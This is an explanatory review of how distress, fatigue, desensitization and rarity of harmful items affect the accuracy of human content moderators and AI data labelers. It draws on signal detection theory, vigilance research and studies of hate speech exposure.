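# Distress and fatigue as sources of error when labeling harmful content

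## Who labels harmful content, and what counts as an error

Online platforms and AI developers depend on people to decide which text, images and video are harmful. These people, called labelers, assign categories or ratings to the material, either as moderators for a platform or as annotators who produce data for training and testing AI systems. The judgments are usually simple in form (safe or unsafe, hate speech or not, remove or leave up), but the material often includes murders, sexual abuse of children, racist abuse and self-harm. Clinicians, journalists and researchers have documented in some detail that people who look at it for a living can become upset, numb or tired. Few people have directly measured whether these states also make the labels less accurate. The answer matters because software learns from these labels which posts to remove and which requests to refuse.

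### The workers, and where their labels go

Nobody has a reliable count of the workforce. *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate of over 100,000 paid moderators worldwide. According to OSHwiki, the encyclopedia of the European Union's workplace safety agency, labor surveys have no occupation code for the job, and platforms hire through chains of subcontractors, which makes moderators even harder to count. Most paid moderators work for contractors, often in offices that resemble call centers, while communities such as Reddit rely on volunteers. Paid moderators judge items one after another from a queue, sometimes for nine or ten hours a day. In the survey behind *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, about three quarters of moderators had seen hate speech on the job and a third had seen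 child sexual abuse material.

Contracted annotators do similar work for AI companies, mostly in low-wage places such as East Africa, India and the Philippines. Crowd workers pick up small paid tasks from online marketplaces. For example, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues recruited 109 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to tag misogynistic tweets (*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, 2023).

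Red-teamers also label harmful content, but they help create the content they label. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes how red-teamers repeatedly play a malicious user, coax an AI model into producing harmful output, and record what it produced and how harmful it could be. For example, a red-teamer might adopt the coded language of white supremacists to find out whether a model will write racist content. Despite this difference, red-teamers, moderators and data labelers face similar psychological challenges, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024).

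Labels are used in takedown decisions, the training sets of classifiers, the refusal and preference data that shape language models, and test sets. A takedown decision takes effect at once. Platforms can also reuse old takedown decisions to train a safety classifier, a model that flags harmful inputs, outputs or posts, and a wrong label there can affect posts that the labeler never saw. Developers of language models use labels for refusal training, which teaches a model which requests to decline, and for preference data, in which a labeler marks the better of two answers and training rewards the model for answers of that kind. Labels also make up the test sets on which developers check the finished system, where a wrong label penalizes a model for a correct answer. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that development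 decisions also depend on those test results.

Platforms are now handing much of the reviewing to software. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) covers the moderators TikTok has fired. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites an Axios report that AI already handled half of Meta's content review in June. Human error still matters because moderation models commonly learn from human labels, and platforms typically send people the cases a model is unsure about, which leaves the remaining reviewers with the harder items.

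### Distress, secondary traumatic stress, desensitization and fatigue

Writers on labeling harmful content use several words for its effects on labelers, often interchangeably. A labeler can experience one of these effects without the others, and there is no reason to assume that they all affect labels in the same way.

Distress is a negative emotional reaction to the material or the work, ranging from passing upset to lasting symptoms. Content need not be gruesome to cause it. Steiger and colleagues mention that some annotators at the Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language datasets, had nightmares and felt overwhelmed after intensive work on ordinary news articles.

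Secondary traumatic stress means trauma symptoms that come from exposure to other people's suffering rather than from an event of one's own. *The risk and resilience factors associated with secondary traumatic stress*, a review of research on school staff, reports that no definition is unanimously accepted. The psychologist Charles Figley used the term for people who learn of a trauma that happened to someone close to them. Moderators rarely know the people in the videos, so applying the term to them extends his meaning. *Invisible workers, hidden dangers*, by Spence, DeMarco and Martellozzo, distinguishes secondary traumatic stress from burnout, which consists of exhaustion, cynicism and a reduced sense of accomplishment. Burnout builds up over time, whereas secondary traumatic stress can follow a single exposure.

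*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 35-year-old woman with no psychiatric history who came to a Barcelona clinic after five years of moderating content that included sexual assault and child abuse. For a year she had had daily panic attacks, intrusive images, insomnia, vivid nightmares and an intense fear for her son's safety. Psychological treatment and an antidepressant helped only in part. Her symptoms were far more severe than tiredness at the end of a shift, and close to the opposite of numbness. They interfered with her capacity to work, but the clinicians did not audit her moderation decisions, so the case is evidence of harm and does not show whether her labels were accurate.

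Desensitization is a weaker emotional or evaluative response to material after repeated exposure. Denk-Florea, Gancz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material*, interviewed 22 staff of one English police organization who worked with material such as child sexual abuse images. These staff reacted most strongly to violence, victims' visible emotions and anything that touched their own lives, and their reactions weakened with time. Staff at that stage may feel little distress on an ordinary day, so a questionnaire about distress could miss the change. According to *When Testing AI Tests Us*, desensitization among moderators seems to occur naturally, as an adaptive practice. A labeler can feel nothing about a video and still see that it breaks the rules. Desensitization would change the label only if it weakened the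 labeler's evaluation, making the video seem less bad.

Fatigue is a reduced capacity or willingness to keep up effort after time on a task, and it can occur without any upsetting material. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, note that quality-control inspectors often detect fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. According to *Fatigue and Human Performance*, fatigue can consist of a drop in performance, a stronger feeling of fatigue, or both. *Approaches to inducing mental fatigue* also includes diminished performance in its description of the state. If falling performance is part of what fatigue means, then "fatigue makes labels worse" is true by definition. To test the claim, a researcher has to measure fatigue separately from label quality, by hours worked or reported tiredness.

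### Error and disagreement

If two labelers look at the same post and only one flags it, whether either made an error depends on what their employer asked them to do.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive labeling, which asks for the labeler's own opinion, from prescriptive labeling, which asks the labeler to apply a written policy. In a small experiment comparing the two, 60 people in three groups of 20 labeled the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered whether they personally felt each post was hateful, another applied detailed guidelines, and a control group got only a short definition of hate speech. Members of the guideline group agreed with one another 94% of the time, compared with 74% in the opinion group and 73% in the control group, so the short definition produced about as much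 agreement as no definition.

If there is a labeling policy, an error is a label that departs from it, and label noise is the total difference between the labels in a dataset and the labels the policy calls for. Without a policy, two people may disagree about whether something is hateful without either of them making an error.

Real policies have gaps, which makes it harder to say what counts as an error. Oesterling and colleagues sort disagreement over safety labels into operational failure (the labeler misunderstands or misapplies the task), policy ambiguity, and value pluralism (people hold different views of what is harmful). They studied a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. The raters were supposed to judge the chatbot's reply, so those who flagged conversations in which the user was offensive but the reply was fine clearly made a mistake. Others flagged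 replies that changed the subject instead of objecting. Experts had marked those replies safe, but the instructions did not settle whether they were, and the raters' view was reasonable. In a conversation about a flat Earth, millennials were more likely than older raters to flag a reply that kindly changed the subject, and it is hard to call either group wrong.

Labelers disagree even when they are experts or language models. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate. When Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label one safety dataset, every pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of the items.

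Most errors caused by fatigue or distress would count as operational failures, since the labeler knows the rule and misapplies it. Desensitization is harder to classify. Suppose that after two years of labeling violent video, a labeler sincerely finds a beating mild. If she is asked whether she personally finds the video disturbing, "no" is a truthful report of her changed opinion, but the same answer may be an error if she is asked whether the video meets the policy's definition of graphic violence.

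One way to separate errors from genuine disagreement is to ask labelers for their reasons. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators explain every label and then judge whether each explanation was valid for its label. A label given for invalid reasons counted as an error. The annotators were judging how one sentence bears on another, which is very different from labeling graphic violence. The method should catch careless clicks, which have no reason behind them. It would probably miss more errors by desensitized labelers, who can give a plausible reason why a borderline video isn't so bad.

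### Gold items and agreement

To score labelers without reviewing everything twice, employers can mix in gold items, which are items with a trusted answer. For the misogyny study by Hettiachchi and colleagues, two of the researchers independently labeled 14,000 tweets, and a third, an expert in anti-discrimination law, reviewed their labels and settled the conflicts. The final set had 140 tweets, 50 of them hateful. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with these labels, and they acknowledge that expert labels are not the same as ground truth. Commercial moderation uses a rougher measure. Moderators often have to be 95% "accurate", which means agreeing with a manager or another assessor 95% of the time, according to Spence and colleagues. The assessor can be wrong, and the policy may have changed recently.

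Where there are no gold items, people fall back on agreement, or how often labelers give the same label. Raw percentages flatter, because two people who call nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the study by Röttger and colleagues, the opinion group had 74% raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.20, which implies that labelers would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance. The guideline group reached a kappa of 0.78. Röttger and colleagues call agreement a useful but noisy measure of quality under a written policy. Agreement cannot prove accuracy, because labelers can agree on the wrong answer. They may misread the rules in the same way, or their labeling may change in similar ways because they work the same queue, quota and ten-hour shift.

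### Sensitivity, criterion and lapses

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, splits "accuracy" into parts that can move separately. Imagine that every item gives the labeler some amount of evidence of harm, a private sense of how bad the thing looks. Harmful items produce more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, so a tasteless joke can look worse than a coded threat. The labeler flags whatever exceeds some threshold. Call the share of harmful items that the labeler flags H, and the share of harmless items that the labeler wrongly flags F. Stanislaw and Todorov give the formulas:

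d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) = 1.28. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the labeler tells harmful items from harmless ones, and zero means the labeler cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the labeler requires before calling an item harmful. Zero means the labeler leans neither way, and a positive value means the labeler leans toward "harmless". The formulas assume that evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of item. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal-spread assumption particularly suspect, and testing it requires graded ratings rather than yes/no labels.

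A labeler who changes only the criterion for flagging posts can catch more harm only by also flagging more harmless posts. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Meta's claim that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans while finding 10% more violations, alongside employees' complaints that the systems remove posts they shouldn't. Meta did not define "mistakes", but if it means wrongful removals, a different criterion alone could not produce both gains. The systems would have to be better than humans at telling harmful posts from harmless ones.

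Errors can also come from lapses, which involve neither quantity. A lapse is an answer that the labeler gives without attending to the item. Lapses produce errors at a constant rate however obvious the item is, according to *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, and ignoring them can seriously distort estimates of the other quantities. Perception researchers commonly attribute lapses to inattention, although this explanation is disputed, as the paper's title suggests.

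A labeler who catches 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 2.56 and a c of 0, since z(0.9) = 1.28 and z(0.1) = −1.28. If only the criterion moves, to 0.5, then z(H) = 1.28 − 0.5 = 0.78 and z(F) = −1.28 − 0.5 = −1.78, so the labeler catches about 78% of harmful items and wrongly flags about 4% of harmless ones. For 1,000 items, 100 of them harmful, the table compares this shift with a fall in d′ to 1.8 and with a labeler who lapses on one item in ten and clicks "harmless" each time.

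| What changes | Harmful items missed (of 100) | Harmless items flagged (of 900) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| Criterion rises to 0.5 | 22 | 34 | 94% |
| Sensitivity falls to 1.8 | 18 | 166 | 82% |
| Lapses on 10% of items | 19 | 81 | 90% |

A manager who looked only at the accuracy in the last column would praise the labeler whose criterion rose and retrain the one whose sensitivity fell, although the first lets more harmful content through. Harmless items outnumber harmful ones nine to one, so the drop in false flags outweighs the rise in misses. A labeler who approved everything unseen would also score 90%. The lapses don't change accuracy. The labeler who lapsed didn't look at a tenth of the items, but the resulting H and F give a d′ of about 2.2 and a c of about 0.2, the same values as for a slightly less sensitive and slightly more lenient labeler.

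A single accuracy score can therefore hide the damage or even make it look like improvement, depending on the mix of items. On a gold set with the proportions Hettiachchi and colleagues used, 50 hateful items to 90 non-hateful ones, the same rise in criterion would leave accuracy at about 90%. On an evenly split set, it would lower accuracy to about 87%. A higher criterion isn't wrong in itself, since a platform may prefer to miss some harm if that means fewer wrongful removals. It becomes an error when the labeler's threshold moves without a change in the policy.

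Agreement between labelers is no safer as a check. If two such labelers work on the same queue, err independently, and their criteria both rise to 0.5, their agreement rises from 82% to 90% of items and their kappa from 0.39 to 0.50, but each misses more than twice as much harm as before.

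## What psychological theory predicts about errors

A tired or upset labeler might lose sensitivity, shift to a different criterion or lapse more often. Psychologists have studied several mechanisms that could cause these changes. Most of their experiments used digits, dots or photographs and lasted minutes, whereas labelers work for months. The results suggest what kinds of error to look for in labeling, and when, but they are not estimates of how many labels go wrong.

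### Time on task

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported that people watching for small, occasional signals detected fewer of them as the session went on. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the effect, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Later experimenters saw the decline begin within five minutes.

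Watchers who miss more signals may have lost sensitivity, raised their criterion, or both. Early researchers disagreed about which it was, and in 1979 Raja Parasuraman proposed that the answer depends on the task. His listeners heard 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some had to notice a tone inside a burst of noise, so each sound contained all the information they needed. Others had to notice when a tone was slightly louder than usual, which meant comparing it with a remembered standard. The criterion rose in every condition, but sensitivity fell only when the sounds came at the faster rate and listeners had to rely on memory.

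See and colleagues (1995) pooled 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions and found a broader loss. Sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions, with an average effect size of 0.71. (The effect size is the fall in sensitivity divided by a measure of statistical error, not a difference in d′ units.) Slowly comparing posts with a remembered policy most resembles the slow tasks that used symbols and relied on memory. Their average effect was 0.78, based on only three conditions.

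*Beyond detection rate* explains why some of these losses may be artifacts. If a watcher's true d′ stays at 3.5 while the criterion rises from 0.75 to 1.25, detection falls from 84% to 69%. False alarms also fall, from about 0.6% to 0.1%, but in a block of 100 harmless items the watcher will often make none either before or after the change. Because z(0) has no finite value, researchers commonly replace a zero with half a false alarm, here a rate of 0.5%. The computed d′ then drops from about 3.6 to 3.1, although only the criterion moved.

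Thomson and colleagues (2016) looked for this artifact by asking people to watch a stream of words for names of four-legged creatures. For one group, some of the other words named creatures without four legs, which led to false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers counted every response, but when they compared just the targets with the other creature names, only the criterion had changed. Critics objected to the study's methods. Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the older literature, and think rejecting sensitivity losses altogether is unwarranted.

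Newer studies also separate lapses from changes in criterion and sensitivity. Researchers vary how obvious the target is and plot the share of "yes" answers against it. A change of criterion slides the S-shaped curve sideways, a loss of sensitivity flattens it, and lapses keep it from reaching 0% or 100% even for the most obvious items. Using this method, McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, found all three changes in 99 young adults. A reply, *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, reanalyzed data from 553 people on a different task and found changes in criterion and lapses but none in sensitivity. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, with 356 people, reached the same result and traced an earlier finding of lost sensitivity to a misspecified statistical model.

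*Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, reports the experiment closest to judging text, because its difficulty lay in interpreting numbers rather than seeing them. In the experiment, 180 people saw a set of four three-digit readings every 1.5 seconds for 12 minutes and pressed a key if the set indicated malicious network activity, which one set in five did. Between the first and last four minutes, the estimated rate of attention lapses rose from 5% to 7%. People's threshold for pressing the key did not change, and they became slightly better at reading the numbers. This improvement partly offset the extra lapses, and detection fell by only about one percentage point, which could be chance.

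The rise in criterion, the most common finding elsewhere, may have little to do with fatigue. Participants may start out expecting too many targets and say "yes" less often as they learn how rare targets are. If so, the criterion should not rise again every shift for a moderator who has worked the same queue for months and already knows how rare targets are. This explanation does not apply to lapses, so of the three changes they are the safest to expect in experienced labelers.

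### Good-enough answers

The economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick later applied it to survey respondents. As questions get harder or motivation drops, respondents take shortcuts, which range from skimming a question to picking an answer at random. Labelers may take similar shortcuts, since a labeling queue is much like a questionnaire with thousands of questions.

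The task that Gyles and colleagues used shows how skimming lowers sensitivity. Normal readings averaged 490 and malicious ones 510, both with a standard deviation of 20. Someone who looked at only one of the four readings could reach a d′ of at most 20/20 = 1. Averaging all four halves the standard deviation to 10, so the best possible d′ is 2. A labeler who reads only the first line of a long post, or watches only the opening seconds of a video, misses evidence in a similar way and loses sensitivity even without a lapse in attention.

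Answering without reading the item is a lapse, and the direction of the resulting error depends on which answer takes the least effort. If "harmful" opens a menu of subcategories and "harmless" loads the next item, the shortcut is to approve. Pay can encourage labelers to skip or skim items. For *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022), researchers paid crowd workers $1.50 for every 30 comments, a rate they chose so that most would earn at least $15 an hour. At that hourly rate, a worker had at most 12 seconds to read each comment and consider eight kinds of rule violation. Workers who read faster and less carefully earned more per hour.

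Satisficing is a failure of willingness, and Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) provide evidence that willingness matters in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*. They had 595 students watch for a zero among forward and backward letter Ds, at about one character a second for nine minutes. Everyone got a ten-second pause after each of the five blocks, but only half the students saw their accuracy score during it. d′ fell by about 0.17 per block in the group without scores and by 0.03 in the group with scores.

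Seeing a score on the screen should not have helped people if nine minutes of watching had drained some mental resource. Robison and colleagues therefore favor theories in which people gradually turn their attention to other things. The experiment used the kind of short, easy task whose sensitivity scores Thomson and colleagues distrust, so some of the apparent loss of sensitivity may be a change in criterion. In either case, feedback helped people even though they had the same rest as everyone else.

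### Disturbing images that hide what follows

A disturbing picture can make people miss what appears soon after it, an effect called emotion-induced blindness. *When Emotion Blinds* describes the original design by Most and colleagues (2005). Participants watched landscape and architecture photos flash by at ten per second and looked for one turned on its side. An irrelevant picture appeared shortly before this target. It was either disturbing (violence, medical trauma or a threatening animal), neutral, or a scrambled version of a disturbing picture. When the target appeared two images later, a fifth of a second, participants were worst at identifying it after a disturbing picture. When it appeared eight images later, they were highly accurate after all three types of picture.

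*The Rapid Perceptual Impact of Emotional Distractors* (Kennedy and Most, 2015) found that the effect can reach the very next image. An exploratory analysis suggested that it begins earlier in people who score high on measures related to negative emotion, so distressed labelers might be more susceptible.

But the blindness lasts less than a second, so a labeler with 12 seconds per comment will have recovered long before the next item loads. Labelers also look for the disturbing material, whereas in these experiments it was a distraction. When the emotional picture is the target, people detect it better than a neutral one, according to *Dissociating and linking divergent effects of emotion on cognition*. A loss of sensitivity is plausible mainly within a single item. For example, a reviewer who plays a video at high speed could miss a face or a caption that appears just after a shooting.

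### Avoidance

A labeler who knows that the next video may be unbearable can look away, mute the sound, decide from the thumbnail or stop working. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) found that toxic content distressed annotators and reduced how long they were willing to work, and that mixing in positive content relieved some of the strain. This is evidence that annotators avoid the work as a whole, but it does not show whether those who kept working rushed the worst items.

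Ordinary lapses affect obvious and subtle items alike, but if labelers looked away from distressing content, they would do so most often on the most upsetting items. Many of these are so plainly forbidden that a half-second glance is enough to remove them correctly. The errors would therefore appear in finer judgments, such as whether a victim is a child, whether footage is news or glorification, or how severe the violence is on a five-point scale. Gold items that test only the choice to remove or keep would miss most of these errors.

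Avoidance could also change who does the labeling. If the people most upset by a type of content label less of it, a larger share of the labels will come from people who are less upset by it. The dataset's average criterion for calling content harmful can then shift even if no individual labeler's criterion changes.

### How common the harmful items are

Harmful items can be very rare in one queue and make up most of another. In visual search, where people look for a target in a picture, rarity alone makes them miss it more often. When Wolfe and colleagues (2005) cut the share of pictures that contained the target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Experience does little to prevent these misses. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals also fail to detect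 fake IDs when fakes are rare.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, mostly because their criterion rises, meaning they need more evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found a very large rise in criterion when targets were rare (a standardized difference of 1.80) and no reliable change in sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets (0.13). The true rise in criterion is probably smaller, since small studies reported the largest rises. Lapses of attention may also contribute. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

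A higher criterion is a sensible response to rarity if the goal is to be right as often as possible. For someone who wants to maximize accuracy, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the share of harmful items. With one harmful item in ten and a d′ of 2.56, this gives ln 9 / 2.56 ≈ 0.86. A labeler with that criterion catches only 66% of the harmful items but labels 95% of all items correctly, which is the score that moderators often have to reach. No other criterion does better at that sensitivity. So a labeler of this skill could satisfy a 95% target only by missing about a third of the harm.

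The opposite can happen when people judge whether each item belongs to a category with fuzzy edges. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For about half the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 trials. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The answers of students who saw a constant mix did not change.

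Levari and colleagues found the same widening when 48 people judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening, and when participants acted as an ethics board and read 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Reviewing proposals is fairly similar to labeling text, because the reviewer also compares something written with a standard.

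Warnings did not prevent the widening. In the dot task, asking people to be consistent did not reduce it, but adding a bonus for the most consistent participants made it about 30% smaller in the statistical model. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor discuss the explanation that people judge items partly by their rank among the items they have seen recently. When the worst items disappear, a middling one ranks as worse than before. But they doubt that the effect is universal, because other researchers found it in judgments of women's body size but not men's.

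Whether rarity raises or lowers the criterion seems to depend largely on feedback. People who are told after each answer whether they were right learn that "no" is usually correct, and their criterion rises. Without feedback, the rise shrinks or disappears in search tasks, and in categorization tasks the criterion tends to fall instead, which widens the category as Levari and colleagues saw. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting cancerous blood cells in which feedback raised the criterion of both experts and novices. Without feedback, neither group's criterion moved significantly.

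Labelers usually work without item-by-item feedback, since an employer who already knew the answers would not need the labels. They should therefore be more likely to widen borderline categories such as harassment than to miss rare cases. A detailed policy might limit this widening by giving labelers fixed examples for comparison, which the students judging blueness did not have. Employers who reveal the answers to gold items give labelers some feedback, which could shift their errors toward missing rare cases.

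The effect also runs in reverse. When Levari and colleagues raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, participants became less likely to call a dot blue. By the same logic, a moderator who transfers from a general queue to one full of extreme violence may soon start to allow content showing mild beatings. The change in the mix of items is enough to cause this without any change in the moderator's feelings, though a manager would probably call it desensitization. If the mix is the cause, the moderator should become stricter again after returning to the old queue.

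### Disgust left over from the last item

Disgust at a post may be a good clue that the post breaks a rule. Incidental disgust comes from something else, such as the previous video, and should not affect the label. Several early experiments suggested that incidental disgust makes moral judgments harsher, which for a labeler would mean a lower threshold for flagging and more flags.

The evidence that incidental disgust affects moral judgment has not held up well. *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* cites a meta-analysis in which the small average effect was not significantly different from zero after correction for publication bias. A related finding, that people judge more leniently after washing their hands or reading words about cleanliness, failed to replicate. *Confounds in “Failed” Replications* argues that the replication had little room to show a difference because 41% of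 its answers were already at "extremely wrong", compared with 28% in the original. That could explain why the replication found no effect, but it is not evidence that the effect exists.

Other kinds of unpleasantness may matter as much as disgust. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) asked people to judge offenses while holding one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. Those with a hand in ice water judged most harshly, particularly for moderate offenses. In a second experiment, though, imitation vomit led people to recommend harsher punishment for purity violations than for other moral violations. A labeler affected this way would at most flag a few extra pieces of borderline sexual material soon after seeing something revolting.

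Anger may be more likely than disgust to make labelers harsher. In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, 400 people each read one of 40 short scenarios, and their moral judgments were much more closely related to their anger at the scenario than to their disgust. Because the anger came from the scenario being judged, the result doesn't show whether anger at one post makes a labeler harsher on the next.

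### Predictions at a labeler's pace

Several of these mechanisms depend on items arriving quickly. In the vigilance experiments, items usually arrived every second or two and disappeared whether or not the watcher had answered, whereas a labeler's item typically stays on the screen until they label it. Emotion-induced blindness needs an even faster stream. When labelers spend several seconds on each item, the most plausible mechanisms are lapses, satisficing, avoidance and shifts caused by the mix of items, none of which requires the labeler to be in distress.

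The mechanisms can also cause opposite errors. Desensitization, which researchers have studied by repeatedly exposing people to hate speech, would make labelers more lenient. Leftover anger or disgust would make them stricter, and so would a queue in which serious harm has become rare. A labeler can be numb to one kind of content and upset by another during the same shift. If an experiment finds no average change, exposure may therefore have no effect, or it may have opposite effects that cancel out.

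Opposite errors can also hide one another. Suppose a labeler lapses on 5% of items and clicks "harmless" each time, and so misses about five of every 100 harmful items. If the labeler's idea of harassment has also widened, so that they wrongly flag five harmless jokes, the total number of flags stays the same, and a manager who tracks only that number won't notice either error.

| Mechanism | Predicted change | Likely effect on labels | Time span | At several seconds per item? |
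|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on task | More lapses, higher criterion; loss of sensitivity disputed | More harm missed | Minutes | Lapses yes, the rest uncertain |
| Satisficing | Lower sensitivity, more lapses | Errors toward the easiest answer | Minutes to months | Yes |
| Emotion-induced blindness | Lower sensitivity to what comes next | Details missed after a shocking image | Under a second | Only within fast video |
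| Avoidance | Less inspection of the worst items | Wrong severity or category | While the item is on screen | Plausible, little tested |
| Rare harm, with feedback | Higher criterion | More harm missed | Hundreds of items | Yes |
| Rare harm, no feedback | Lower criterion on borderline items | More harmless items flagged | Hundreds of items | Yes |
| Incidental disgust | Lower criterion | More harmless items flagged | Probably minutes | Possible, weak evidence |
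| Desensitization | Higher criterion | More harm missed | Repeated exposure | Yes |

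## Does repeated exposure change how harmful material is judged?

Labelers who see violent or hateful material every day often find that it bothers them less over time. It is harder to tell whether they also start to label it differently, partly because researchers use "desensitization" for several outcomes. People may feel less emotion, such as disgust or pity, when they see an item. They may rate it as less severe, say a 4 instead of a 6 on a seven-point scale of offensiveness. Or they may choose a different policy label, such as "allowed" instead of "hate speech". Most researchers have measured feelings or ratings in members of the public who had never worked as labelers.

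### Finding hate speech less offensive

*Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) combined two national surveys in Poland with a laboratory experiment. In the first survey, 1,007 adults said how often they came across hate speech about Muslims or gay people and rated the offensiveness of six derogatory statements from one to seven. They also said whether they would accept members of those groups as co-workers, neighbors or relatives, a common measure of prejudice. People who came across hate speech more often found the statements less offensive and were more prejudiced. The other survey found a similar pattern among 682 people aged 16 to 18.

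The surveys can't show which came first, since prejudiced people may spend time where hate speech is common. In the experiment, 76 students believed they were judging the design and readability of five pages from discussion forums. According to Pacific Standard's *How Hate Speech Boosts Bigotry and Intolerance*, half of them saw one hateful comment among the five comments on each page. All the students then rated 15 statements that disparaged various groups. Those who had seen the hateful comments rated the statements as significantly less offensive and showed more prejudice.

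Soral and colleagues call this a loss of sensitivity to hate speech, but all 15 statements were hateful, so the ratings can't show whether the students became worse at telling hateful statements from harmless ones (d′). The students may instead have found everything a little milder, which in a labeler would be a change of criterion.

*Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 55 studies and converted their results to a common scale. It puts the effect on prejudice in Soral and colleagues' experiment at 0.47 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.93. The review lists this as a fall in the intention to discriminate, the opposite of what Soral and colleagues reported, but the scale measures how readily people would accept a minority, so a lower score probably means more prejudice. If the true effect is 0.47,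 an experiment of this size would reach statistical significance only about half the time. One significant result is therefore weak evidence, and the true effect could be much smaller.

The review also pools the students' offensiveness ratings with a second experiment on how strongly people react against hateful content. The average effect is close to zero, but the confidence interval runs from −1.22 to 1.28, and the reported spread implies that the two experiments found effects of roughly 0.6 standard deviations in opposite directions. The participants in the second experiment were Muslims in Germany, and the hateful content targeted Muslims. People may react more strongly when they are the target, but with only one experiment on each side, this is a guess. Madriaza and colleagues conclude that exposure does not seem to produce negative emotions about the content, but the interval is so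 wide that the effect is better described as unknown.

Even the effect on prejudice, which more researchers have studied, is uncertain. Across eight experiments, exposure to hate worsened attitudes toward the targeted groups by 0.41 standard deviations. Correcting for unpublished studies changes the estimate to −0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. However, the reviewers caution that eight experiments are too few for the correction to be reliable.

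Slurs that break no rule might also make later hate speech seem milder. PsyPost's *When reclaiming derogatory language goes wrong* describes an experiment in which some participants heard homophobic language they believed came from a pride event. Conservatives and moderates in this group then rated ordinary anti-gay hate speech as less offensive than did people who had heard neutral clips. If this holds for labelers, the harmless posts in their queue could contribute to desensitization.

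### Feeling less

Researchers can measure feeling by recording bodily reactions, which people can't easily fake to look compassionate. In *Desensitization to hate speech*, an experiment with 56 people, participants' heart rates slowed after they read hateful comments.

Pluta, Mazurek and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms of the ability to understand*, scanned the brains of 30 Polish adults. Fifteen read hateful comments about Arab and Muslim immigrants. The other 15 read comments on economic, legal and political issues, which could be just as bad-tempered but did not attack a minority. Each person read comments in four sessions of three and a half minutes. After each session, they read short stories about Polish or Arab men, half of whom were in physical pain, and rated their empathy with each man from 1 to 4.

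The groups differed in one brain region, the right temporoparietal junction, which is active when people work out what someone else thinks or intends. In people who had read hateful comments, this region's response was 0.81 standard deviations lower for painful stories than for painless ones. In the other group the difference was 0.08. The effect did not depend on the man's ethnicity, so it was not confined to the people the comments had insulted. The comments had no significant effect on the regions most closely tied to sharing someone else's pain.

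Self-rated empathy with the men in pain averaged 3.23 after hateful comments and 3.55 after the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the ratings don't show that empathy was unaffected, because the experiment had only 15 people per group. The difference is nearly half a standard deviation, and an experiment would need about 75 people per group to detect one that size four times out of five. The brain result is also uncertain, because small experiments that find an effect tend to overestimate it, and less activity in one region is only indirect evidence that people were thinking less about others' minds. Pluta and colleagues did not test how long the effect lasts.

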